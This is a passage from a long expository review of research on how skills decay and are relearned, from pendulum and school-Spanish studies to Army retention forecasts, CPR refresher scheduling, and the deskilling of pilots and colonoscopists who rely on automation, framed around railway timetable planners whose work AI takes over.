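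The researchers recruited seven people, and five finished. They excluded one of these because that person had not improved, but this is the kind of learner who might have forgotten most. The other four returned after six months for two trials at the same rhythm, and none showed a significant loss. However, the researchers had only two trials to compare with 15 from the end of practice, so they could easily have missed a modest loss.

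Two of the four came back after eight years and did 15 trials a day on three consecutive days. Both could still swing three against one from the start. One was as steady as before, while the other was slightly less steady on the first day but not significantly so on the second and third. Both had also kept personal habits of swinging that nobody had taught them, such as where in its arc one hand was when the other changed direction.

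The savings depend on how much of the original practice counts as learning. The less steady of the two needed at most 15 trials to recover, compared with 300 in the original practice, a savings of at least 95%. But people had stopped getting steadier after five to seven sessions, or 75 to 105 trials. If only those trials count, the savings are 80 to 86%.

One part of the skill did not last eight years. At first the rhythm of the slow hand interferes with the fast one, making every third swing a little too large. This error shrank throughout the 20 sessions, though in three of the four people it shrank several times more slowly than their unsteadiness did. It was still low after six months. After eight years it had returned in both people, and Park and colleagues saw no sign of improvement over the three days.

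In this experiment, people lost the part of the skill that had taken longest to learn. Park and colleagues compare this with piano playing, where a lapsed player loses the finer aspects sooner than the gross movements. The loss would not matter to someone who only had to swing the pendulums three against one. A planner who returned with a similar loss might still draw up a timetable without conflicts but no longer sense which connections will fail on a wet Monday morning. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it tested only two people swinging pendulums.

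### School Spanish over fifty years

Timetabling depends on knowledge as well as practised movement, and the evidence on knowledge that covers the longest period comes from Bahrick. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), he tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school or college, some recently and others up to 50 years earlier.

Following one class for 50 years was impractical, so Bahrick used a cross-sectional design. He tested each person once and compared people who had taken their last Spanish course at different times. He asked how many courses they had taken, what grades they had received, and how much Spanish they had read, written, spoken or heard since. He then used regression to estimate how much people with the same training would remember after different intervals.

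The resulting curve shows scores falling steeply for three to six years, staying about level for roughly the next 25, and then declining again. Most participants had used too little Spanish in the meantime for occasional practice to explain the plateau. Bahrick called this lasting state of knowledge "permastore", a play on permafrost.

He found that the plateau was higher for people who had taken more courses or earned better grades, so they kept more knowledge for decades. His analysis of individual items suggests why. People forgot some items within about six years and remembered others for more than 25, with almost nothing in between. On this account, extra training moves more items into the lasting group. A former student remembers some words and rules and has lost others, rather than keeping a blurred version of everything she once knew.

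Bahrick's curve helps explain the opposite findings of the meta-analyses. Nearly all the studies they covered ended within a year, too early to detect a plateau that begins three to six years after the last lesson.

His design has its own weaknesses. People who took Spanish in the 1930s may have differed from those who took it in the 1970s in ways that grades and course counts do not capture. Older volunteers had to remember their grades from fifty years earlier. People who had forgotten all their Spanish may also have been less willing to take a test on it, which would make the plateau look higher than it is.

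Some evidence counts against the idea that more training sets a higher plateau. Gawron describes another part of the 1958 tracking research, in which 465 students practised for either one hour or eight. After two years without practice, the eight-hour group performed no better than the one-hour group. Gardlin and Sitterley quote an earlier review by Naylor and Briggs, who concluded that the benefit of extra training disappears if the interval without practice is long enough.

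Those were laboratory tracking tasks and finger mazes, though, and eight hours of training is only one working day. Bahrick's students had spent years on Spanish, with homework, examinations and gaps between lessons. A plateau may well appear only after training of that length. Nobody has run an equivalent study on people who practised a profession for twenty years and then stopped.

### Why relearning is fast

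A plateau in what people retain doesn't explain why someone who performs like a beginner on Monday can be competent by Wednesday. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation in *A New Theory of Disuse and an Old Theory of Stimulus Fluctuation* (1992), which gives every memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind given the cues present at the moment.

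Storage strength and retrieval strength can differ widely. A planner on duty knows which platform is closed for repairs this week, so that fact has high retrieval strength, but she'll have no trace of it next year because its storage strength is low. Ten years after she leaves, she may be unable to say how many minutes a train needs to turn round at a terminus she scheduled every working day, a fact that now has low retrieval strength but still has high storage strength.

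The Bjorks then make a series of assumptions about how the two strengths change:

1. Whether a person can recall or do something now depends only on its retrieval strength.
2. Study and use both add to storage strength, and nothing reduces it.
3. People can keep only a limited amount within easy reach. When they learn or recall other things, the retrieval strength of what they are not using falls.
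4. It falls more slowly for material with high storage strength.
5. When they practise again, retrieval strength rises faster for material with high storage strength.
6. Practice adds most to storage strength when retrieval strength is low, that is, when the person has to struggle.

The first three imply that the planner fails on her first day back even though she has lost none of her learning, and the fifth implies that she recovers quickly. The sixth implies that refresher training should make a skill more durable than before if the lapsed expert relearns it after it has become hard to retrieve. Hill's recovery at 25 years may partly explain why he could relearn at 50 years.

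The theory's central idea appeared earlier in Thorndike's *The Psychology of Learning* (1921). Thorndike pointed out that a connection in memory can be too weak to produce an answer but still have some strength, which can be measured by how much more easily the person relearns it. Strength can also differ among things people know perfectly. Two answers may both be certain today, but one may stay nearly certain for 50 days and the other for 20. A railway could not detect this difference from its planners' latest timetable alone.

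#### One strength or two

The weak point is the second assumption, that storage strength never falls. No one can observe storage strength directly, and the Bjorks do not say how many hours of relearning a given storage strength should save, so the assumption is compatible with almost any relearning time. Ebbinghaus took longer to relearn as the weeks passed, but this does not refute the assumption, because the Bjorks can attribute it to falling retrieval strength.

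Murre and Chessa's proof treats memory as a single strength, so savings of 54% would mean that about half the memory had gone. In the Bjorks' account, no storage strength has been lost, and the remaining 46% is the work needed to make the skill accessible again.

The railway needs to choose between the two theories only for intervals at which nobody has measured relearning times, since both sides would accept measured times. If a single strength fades steadily, savings should approach zero after 40 years, leaving a lapsed expert hardly better than a newcomer, whereas if storage strength is permanent, a retired planner should always have an advantage. The men in Montana still had an advantage after 15 years from 24 minutes of practice, which is hard to reconcile with steady fading at rates close to those in the meta-analyses.

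Quick relearning might also have little to do with long-term memory. Neuroscience News' *Short-Term Memories Key to Rapid Motor-Skill Learning, Not Long-Term Memory* reports Harvard research in which short-term rather than long-term memories drove the fast relearning of movements. If that generalises, people may relearn quickly because they have become faster at forming short-term memories for that kind of movement, and quick relearning would be poor evidence that they had retained the original skill. The cause matters little to a railway as long as its planners can still relearn quickly after their time away.

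### People out of work

The psychologists tested volunteers, mostly on tasks they had learned only for the experiments. Economists have examined people who stopped working, and two of their studies seem to conflict.

Jonathan Cohen, Andrew Johnston and Attila Lindner (2023), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, used German surveys that measured the same people's skills more than once. They found no measurable decline in general skills while people were out of work. Repeated measurement matters because those who stay unemployed longest may have been less skilled to begin with, so comparing them with the recently unemployed could make it look as if their skills had decayed.

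In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (2022), Michael Dinerstein, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Constantine Yannelis studied teachers in Greece who had waited for posts in state schools. The way the state assigned posts made the length of the wait partly a matter of luck, which helped the economists separate the effect of waiting from differences in teachers' ability. Each additional year a teacher spent without formal employment lowered their students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations. Using a simple model of how teaching skill affects results, the economists estimated that the skill depreciates by 4.3% a year, while a year of experience adds 6.8%.

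The results most likely differ because the teams measured different things. People without a job still read, do sums, use computers and deal with others, so they keep practising most general skills, but teachers out of work don't keep explaining fractions to a class. The surveys may also have been too coarse to detect a loss of a few per cent over several months, which an economist can find in the results of thousands of students. Planning timetables is a specific skill that people don't practise at home, so the results for teachers are the better guide.

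Even their loss is slow compared with the estimates in the meta-analyses. A planner who lost 4.3% of her remaining skill every year would still have 64% of it after ten years, and would take about 16 years to lose half, instead of six to 13 months. The two figures measure different things, one the output of workers and the other a test score relative to the gain from a course, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The teachers' waits were also much shorter than 16 years, so the half-life is an extrapolation, and it would be wrong if the yearly rate of loss falls or rises over longer gaps.

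Neither team measured how fast people recovered on returning, which is the main claim of the relearning research. It would make a great difference. Suppose that a returning worker regained skill only at the ordinary rate of experience, 6.8% a year. After ten years away she would need

ln(1 ÷ 0.64) ÷ ln(1.068) ≈ 6.8 years

to return to her old level. If she regained it as quickly as Swift regained his typing, in about a fifth of the original time, she might need months. The estimates of depreciation cannot settle which is right.

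### What counts as recovery

The tasks in the laboratory studies are nearly all movements that people repeat many times a minute. Someone keeping a stylus on a target makes hundreds of corrections in a quarter of an hour, so it is not surprising that she regains the skill in that time. A railway planner might meet a particular kind of conflict, such as a freight train that needs the same single track as a late express, once a week. However good her storage strength, she can't refresh her skill at resolving such conflicts faster than they occur, unless the railway gives her old cases to practise on.

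Gardlin and Sitterley found that, in the laboratory, after equal intervals without practice, people needed much more time to regain the level they had reached in training on procedural tasks, made of separate steps, than on continuous tracking. They doubted that these were distinct kinds of task and thought the difference lay mostly in how well organised the steps were. They also found that recovery was generally slower when the interval was longer, the task was harder, or people had originally reached a higher level. All three conditions apply to a planner who left after 20 years and returns ten years later.

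The evidence for very long intervals is also thin. Ammons counted only 11 studies of movement skills between 1920 and the late 1980s with gaps of more than three months, and none had a gap longer than two years. Maeda (2018) still describes research on long-term motor memory as scarce. Hill's study and Swift's six-year juggling test each had one subject, and the pendulum study had two by the end. People who volunteer to be tested on an old skill may be those who expect to do well, and an experimenter who tests himself has a strong reason to try hard.

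We also don't know what such subjects did between tests. Gardlin and Sitterley report that Naylor and Briggs found people keep movement skills significantly better if they rehearse them mentally. Over 25 years, Hill almost certainly saw a typewriter or imagined the keys. His result is therefore a weaker measure of pure disuse, but it is only slightly less useful to planners as a forecast, because the people they plan for can rehearse too.

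The standard a person has to get back to matters more than any of this. Swift needed to regain the speed of a man with 50 hours' practice. The men in Montana had to match what they had achieved in 24 minutes as students. A railway needs planners who can sign off a timetable on which passengers' safety and several companies' income depend. A person can stay well above a beginner's level for 30 years and still need retraining to do the job.

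Suppose that the railway scores planners from zero to 100, where 100 is the best that anyone achieves, and requires 80 before they may work unsupervised. Newcomers take 1,000 hours to get there, and they improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so that their score after h hours is

score = 100 × (1 − e^(−h ÷ 621))

A planner leaves with a score of 90, and her skill declines for a few years before settling at 65, a level a newcomer reaches after about 650 hours. If she improves from there at the newcomer's pace, she needs another 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of full-time practice, before she is allowed to work alone. Her savings are 65%, which is high by the standards of the experiments, but the railway would still have no timetable office for two months. If she relearns twice as fast as a newcomer learns, she needs a little over four weeks. If her skill settles at 75 instead of 65,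 she needs less than four weeks even at the newcomer's pace.

These numbers are invented. The ones that matter are the height of the plateau and the speed of relearning above it. Bahrick's work suggests that the height of the plateau depends on how much people learned before they stopped. Most of the evidence on relearning speed comes from skills that people learned in a few hours or weeks.

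## The case that decay depends on the task and can be predicted

In the early 1980s, US Army researchers retrained howitzer crews on 22 tasks and tested them about two months later. Every soldier could still pick the right powder charge, but only one in five could align the gun's telescope with its barrel, so an average rate of skill decay would not have described either task.

The researchers concluded that each task has its own forgetting curve, and that someone who knows the task well can estimate it in advance. If they are right, a railway could work out, before any of its planners leave, which parts of timetabling they will forget first.

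### How differently skills fade

*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes three years of such tests. Soldiers from three occupations practised tasks until they could do them without error, then returned at least two months later.

Mechanics who repaired tracked vehicles lost almost no accuracy. After two months they averaged fewer than one error per task. They worked more slowly, but nearly all were back to standard within two attempts. They had the technical manual open during both training and testing, so they had little to remember.

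A total of 165 infantrymen trained on 18 tasks, which they did without manuals. Two months later, the first group to be retested could not name any vehicle correctly, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, but they still did well on some of the physical tasks. Over the next two months, soldiers got worse at most of the mental tasks and stayed about level on most of the physical ones.

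When gunners failed a task, they usually failed on one or two steps that the equipment didn't prompt them to do. For example, to align the telescope they had to subtract 2.3 units from the gun's elevation, a correction specific to that model, and they kept forgetting it or getting it wrong. A similar step for a planner might be applying the rule that trains from one platform need two extra minutes to clear the junction.

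Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found a similar split in an instrument-flying experiment that compared five training trials with ten. After four months without practice, people had lost far more of the procedures than of their ability to control the aircraft.

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines a short procedure with a tiring movement, and people lose the skill quickly. McKenna (1985) noted that earlier researchers had found worse performance at almost every interval they tested, with severe losses after only six weeks. Knowledge of CPR seems to last better. In *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, a randomised trial of two kinds of course, participants' knowledge declined slightly in the first six months and then held steady until the twelfth.

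### Scoring a task

No army can test every soldier on every task, so researchers built the User's Decision Aid, a form that a trainer can fill in at a desk. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) explains how to use it. The trainer answers up to ten questions about a task and adds up the points. The higher the total, the longer people are expected to keep the skill.

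The table scores two tasks, changing a car wheel and rerouting one train when a line closes. The points come from the manual, but the answers are illustrative guesses.

| Question | Possible points | Changing a wheel | Rerouting a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people use a memory aid, such as a manual? | 0 or 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| How good is the aid? | 1 to 56 | Skipped | Skipped |
| How many steps? | 0 to 25 | Six to ten: 12 | Six to ten: 12 |
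| Must the steps follow a set order? | 0 to 10 | All of them: 5 | Some of them: 0 |
| Can you tell from the task whether you are doing it right? | 0 to 22 | At most steps: 19 | At a few steps: 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | 0 to 40 | No: 40 | No: 40 |
| How much thinking does it take? | 0 to 37 | Almost none: 37 | Complex: 3 |
| How many facts must you memorise? | 0 to 20 | One to three: 18 | Four to eight: 13 |
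| How hard are they to remember? | 0 to 34 | Not hard: 31 | Somewhat hard: 12 |
| How much hand skill does it take? | 0 to 16 | A little: 0 | None: 2 |
| Total | | 162 | 93 |

A formula turns the total into the share of people who can still do the task w weeks after they last did it correctly:

share = 100 × ((total − 80) ÷ 100)^(w ÷ 8)

At eight weeks the exponent is 1, so the share is the total minus 80, which gives 82% for changing a wheel and 13% for rerouting a train. By 24 weeks they fall to 55% and less than 1%.

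Written instructions make a large difference to the score. If the railway gave its planners a very good guide to rerouting, they would have only a few simple facts to remember. The score would rise from 93 to 143, and the predicted share who could still do the task after eight weeks would rise from 13% to 63%. The case of the mechanics with manuals suggests that this effect is real, although according to the user's manual, such aids help less with reasoning than with rote memory.

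The form predicts how many people can do the whole task without a mistake. That number can fall much faster than each person's skill. Four months after training, only 9% of the gunners chose the right shell and fuze for every order, but the average gunner still got about two-thirds of the steps right. A lapsed expert who remembers that much fails the test but may need very little refresher training.

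#### Where the points come from

Rose and colleagues had eight people answer questions about 54 infantry and basic-training tasks, for which they already had results from about two months after training. They scored each answer by the average pass rate of the tasks that received it, then used regression to weight the questions. The weighted scores explained 79% of the variation in pass rates between tasks.

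The points are least reliable for the answers that matter most to professional work. None of the 54 tasks required "very complex" thinking (the manual's examples are planning an attack and troubleshooting complicated equipment), and none came with an excellent memory aid. The researchers set the points for those answers by judgement.

### Predictions against tests

The researchers checked the form by comparing its predictions with the gunners' results. The table shows the percentage of soldiers who passed each of six tasks, and the average for all 22, with the predictions in brackets.

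| Task | About 2 months | About 4 months | About 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the powder charge | 100 (94) | 100 (88) | 99 (83) |
| Check that the machine gun works | 98 (78) | 96 (61) | 100 (47) |
| Set up the collimator, an aiming device | 95 (65) | 49 (42) | 93 (27) |
| Choose the shell and fuze | 63 (61) | 9 (37) | 30 (23) |
| Sight a target | 36 (51) | 19 (26) | 34 (13) |
| Align the telescope with the barrel | 20 (32) | 21 (10) | 45 (3) |
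| Average of all 22 tasks | 75 (71) | 60 (53) | 79 (41) |

The form ranked the tasks very well at two months, when its predicted pass rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.61 at four months and 0.71 at six. If the formula is right, the time for half the soldiers to forget how to do a task ranges from about five weeks for aligning the telescope to about 90 weeks for choosing the powder.

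The predicted levels were less accurate than the ranking. Rose and colleagues reported an error of about half a percentage point per task for an earlier round of predictions, but that figure is the difference between two averages, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the final comparison, the typical prediction at two months was off by about nine points.

The six-month results are a more serious problem. The gunners did better than they had at either earlier test, and beat the average prediction by 38 points. Many had practised in the meantime, which the formula assumes they had not. But about 70% reported individual training before the four-month test, where they did worst, and only about 45% before the six-month test, so practice can't fully explain the improvement. The infantrymen also improved dramatically at six months, but Rose and colleagues set those results aside because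 of how the unit had handled the test. The form's tables run to 12 months, but neither group's results confirmed the predicted losses at six.

Nobody in the project tested the finished form on tasks that had played no part in building it. Rose and colleagues stress that the gunners' tasks had no part in setting the points, but they chose the formula, from several dozen candidates, for how well it fitted the gunners' results at two and four months. They added the question about time limits because earlier predictions had been too high for the gunners' timed tasks, then recalculated the points with those tasks included.

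A much simpler measure, the share of gunners who passed a task at their first attempt before the retraining, predicted later pass rates almost as well as the form, with correlations of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75. People tended to forget the tasks that were hard at first, so a trainer could find those tasks by seeing where learners struggle. The form needs no testing, which the researchers thought was a decisive advantage for an army. A railway with 40 planners might prefer to watch newcomers learn and note where they get stuck.

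### Predicting one person's skill

The form describes a group and cannot identify which planner will forget. Aptitude tests didn't help much either. Of the 164 correlations Rose and colleagues calculated between the gunners' aptitude scores and their later performance, only 31 were statistically significant.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory use a person's own practice record instead. Their Predictive Performance Equation rests on three findings that Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark take from memory research: performance improves with practice, falls with time since practice, and lasts longer when people spread their practice out. Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, give the version below. It starts with a quantity called activation, which stands for how strong the skill is now:

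activation = (N + a)^0.1 × T^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions, and a accounts for earlier experience. The small exponent means each session adds less than the one before, and ten times as much practice raises activation by only about 26%. T is the average age of the sessions, weighted toward recent ones.

The decay rate, d, depends on the gaps between sessions:

d = b + m × average of (1 ÷ ln(gap))

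Longer gaps make the last term smaller, so a skill that someone practised at wide intervals fades more slowly. A final step converts activation into a score between 0 and 1:

performance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((threshold − activation) ÷ s))

The threshold is the activation at which a person scores 50%, and s sets how sharply the score changes around it. The researchers estimate a, b, m and the threshold separately for each person.

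Suppose two trainees each have four sessions, one at weekly intervals and the other every 30 days. Measure time in days and let a = 0, b = 0.05, m = 0.2, s = 0.1 and the threshold be 0.5, all invented values. Six months after her last session, the weekly trainee has a T of 190 days, and

d = 0.05 + 0.2 ÷ ln(7) = 0.153

activation = 4^0.1 × 190^(−0.153) = 0.515

performance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((0.5 − 0.515) ÷ 0.1)) = 54%

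For the monthly trainee, T is 222 days and d is 0.109, so activation is 0.638 and performance is 80%. Both trainees would have scored 98% on the day after their last session.

#### Tests on resuscitation

Gluck and colleagues applied the equation to young adults who had learned resuscitation to get a German driving licence. A manikin scored their performance from 0 to 100%, and the standard was 75%. At the first test, only two of the 35 who stayed in the study reached 75%, and many scored below 25%. After a short video and a few minutes of practice with live feedback, most met the standard. The researchers fitted the equation to three sessions and published a prediction for each person before the fourth session, which took place about a year later.

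According to *Deconvolving a Complex, Real-Life Task*, which appears to cover the same experiment, the equation did predict long-term performance. Laboratory tests of rhythm, word learning and general reasoning did not correlate with any aspect of that performance.

A larger trial tested whether the equation can help decide when people should train. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, gave 475 nursing students four training sessions and then a year of refreshers. One group returned every three months and another every six. For the rest, software based on the equation set dates meant to bring each student back before their chest-compression score fell below 75.

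After a year, students on personal schedules did compressions as well as those who returned every three months, and better than those who returned every six months (d = 0.34). Their scores also varied less. They attended 3.28 sessions on average, compared with four for the three-month group, and about half of them needed only two.

That is a good result for the equation, though 250 students had dropped out by the end, probably mostly because they had graduated. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and three of the study's five authors hold patents on the software. The software could not set a gap longer than six months, which was the most common gap before the final test. The trial therefore shows that the equation can identify people who need practice within weeks, but not whether it can predict that someone will still be competent after two years.

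### What slows decay

#### Extra practice

The pooled studies favoured overlearning, but the Army found little lasting benefit. Gunners practised half of their tasks until they got each one right once, and the other half until they got each one right three times. Two months later, 80% of those with the extra practice could record the gun's position data correctly, compared with 31% of the others. Most tasks showed no such gap, and the overall advantage disappeared in later tests. But two more correct runs is very little extra practice, and Rose and colleagues allow that more training might have helped.

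Extra practice may also do little if people learn the steps by rote. In one task, the gunners had to check a measuring instrument by setting one dial to zero and the other to one, levelling it, swapping the settings and seeing whether it stayed level. Many soldiers set both dials to zero and then both to one, and concluded the instrument was broken. If they had understood what the check was for, they would have seen why this could not work.

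#### Spacing

In the nursing trial, students whose four initial sessions were a day or a week apart finished training with better compression scores than those whose sessions were one or three months apart (d = 0.30), but they then lost that lead. Without a refresher, their scores declined significantly over the next three or six months, while the scores of students with widely spaced sessions did not.

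By then the two groups did not differ significantly, according to the paper's results section, although its abstract states that the widely spaced group was ahead. So spacing slowed the loss but did not improve later performance, at least over this interval. Wide spacing also takes longer (nine months for four sessions at three-month intervals), so a railway that needs planners soon may prefer to train them quickly and schedule refreshers later, as Oermann and colleagues recommend.

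*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people keep resuscitation skills better after spaced training than after a single session. The review cautions that many of the studies had short follow-ups and that several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

#### Occasional use

Very short refreshers can be enough to retain a skill. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of resuscitation training for children's hospitals, describes a 2011 trial by Sutton and colleagues in which 89 hospital staff trained in sessions of about five minutes. Staff were 2.3 times as likely to retain the skill after two sessions and 2.9 times as likely after three.

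Researchers disagree about how often people need CPR refreshers. Oermann and colleagues found that six months between refreshers was too long for many students. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between refreshers every three months and every six, but the average scores of 96% and 95% were so close to the maximum that a difference would be hard to detect.

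### Beyond a year, and for veterans

The user's manual limits the Decision Aid to one year. Predictions well beyond that would be unrealistic because the formula is exponential, with no plateau like the one Bahrick found for school Spanish. It implies that after ten years without practice, only two or three people in a million could still change a wheel.

The Predictive Performance Equation gives more plausible predictions over long intervals because the losses it predicts slow down. With the invented values above, the weekly trainee would score 15% after ten years and the monthly trainee 43%. But small changes in b or m would change those figures a lot, and the tests on resuscitation covered only about a year.

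Neither method suits a planner's whole job. Drawing up a complete timetable involves more than ten steps, very complex thinking and many technical facts. Even with no time limit, it would score around 53 on the Army's form, and the formula cannot give a percentage for any total below 80. The form works better on individual parts of the job. The railway can use it to rank those tasks and decide which rules to write down first.

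The form also has no question about experience, so a recruit and a sergeant with 20 years' service get the same curve. The Air Force equation has a term for earlier experience, but it is hard to fill in for someone who learned long ago. Gluck and colleagues tried including the first-aid course that people had taken for their driving licence. They had no scores from the course, so they assumed everyone had reached 75% at the time. This made the predictions for the third session less accurate, and they left the course out. A railway is unlikely to have past scores for its former planners either.

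## Whether experts keep their skill while a machine does the work

When AI takes over timetabling, the railway may keep some of its planners to check the results, but they would no longer draw up timetables themselves. They could take the work back almost at once if checking timetables exercises the skill of making them, but otherwise they may have forgotten nearly as much as colleagues who left for other jobs.

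Machines have done some of the work of pilots and doctors for years, and researchers have tested what these experts can still do without them. Hardly any studies have measured how the experts' skills change over a longer period without the machines.

### Pilots who watch the automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point of the route to the next.

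The pilots flew with three levels of automation. In one, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In another, the pilots moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which movements to make. In the third, they had neither and relied on the basic instruments. In a separate test, they navigated by radio beacons instead of the computer.

Casner and colleagues counted an error when, for example, a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The first three rows below come from arrivals flown by hand on the basic instruments, and the rest come from navigating without the computer.

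| Task | Attempts with an error |
|---|---|
| Stay on course | 2% |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 10% |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 15% |
| Tune a radio beacon | 6% |
| Fly to the beacon | 6% |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 19% |
| Set the course for the final approach | 25% |
| Turn to the right heading after abandoning the landing | 38% |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 44% |

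With the autopilot on, the pilots still missed 8% of the speeds and 2% of the altitudes during the arrival, so flying by hand made them only a little less accurate. They did much worse at navigation, where only one of the 16 avoided a significant error.

The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. They went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read a descent off the chart, said it aloud, and then didn't begin it. Mengelkoch and colleagues had found a similar split in people who gave up flying for four months. This is bad news for the railway, because nearly all of a planner's work is assessing the situation and deciding what comes next.

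However, the pilots had not practised the two kinds of skill equally. Eleven of the 16 said they sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, while none ever practised navigating by beacons alone, so some of the difference may reflect how long they had gone without each skill. Hand-flying also got worse under pressure. When the pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6% in the other. The paper's text and table seem inconsistent about which condition had the higher rate.

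#### Faulty instruments

The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they often failed to act on it. When an altimeter was faulty, 31% did not visibly check the other altimeters, and 75% followed the false reading until they were more than 300 feet from their intended altitude.

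The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one of the pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing their lift. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

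#### Whether watching counts as practice

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of their answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

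Casner and colleagues infer that supervision can preserve a skill if the supervisor keeps doing the thinking. Airlines already expect crews to do some of this. When the computer works out where to begin a descent, the pilots are supposed to check it with their own rough calculation. By this reasoning, a planner would stay in practice by working out how to reroute a late train before looking at the AI system's answer, but not by only approving it.

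Sixteen pilots and one day of testing are weak evidence for that inference. A pilot whose mind wanders in the simulator may make mistakes because she isn't concentrating, however she flew over the past ten years. Nobody had watched these pilots supervise their computers or tested them before they began to. Casner and colleagues also chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to, so some of the errors may be ordinary ones that navigators also made in the 1970s. They didn't retrain anyone, so their results don't show how long relearning takes.

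A later study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that airline pilots' hand-flying depended far more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their total experience or the time since their training (cited in Krakauer 2026, *Competitive and Complementary Tools*). This suggests that watching the autopilot is poor practice for flying by hand, because otherwise total experience should have counted for more.

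### Doctors who examine the bowel with and without AI

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for adenomas with a camera, in an examination called a colonoscopy. The usual measure of how well they do this is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. They were taking part in a trial, so they used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

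Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648) when working without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

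The doctors had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and may simply have searched less carefully. In the pooled studies, students who stopped practising altogether took about six months to lose half of what they had gained in accuracy. These doctors had practised for decades and still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so if they lost skill, they lost it surprisingly fast. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

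The centres never removed the AI system, so the study can't show whether the experts lost skill or changed their behaviour. A change in behaviour might reverse within days of the system's removal, while a lost skill would need retraining.

#### Objections and replies

The doctors were much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the four centres take patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors could miss adenomas without having lost any skill, and nobody had recorded how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. Budzyń and colleagues list both problems among the study's limitations.

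The examinations with AI make this explanation more plausible. In the same three months, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors got worse and AI made up for part of the loss. But the figures would be the same if haste or a different mix of patients had lowered detection for everybody and AI had then added three points.

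The drop was also uneven. Five women did about a quarter of the examinations, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, since a group that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

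Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only half right, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is close to the 21% relative drop in the detection rate, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are so rare that a moderate loss could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

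Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the drop but interpreted it as "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors can spend their attention on other things, such as exposing every part of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors would need without the tool, for instance through regular periods with the AI system off. But the Polish centres already had such periods, about every other day, and the drop appeared during them.

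In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to spot and that the study had left out of its detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss might indeed be larger for these, since finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

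#### Three years in Japan

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the examinations they did without AI. Those who started below 25% neither improved nor declined significantly.

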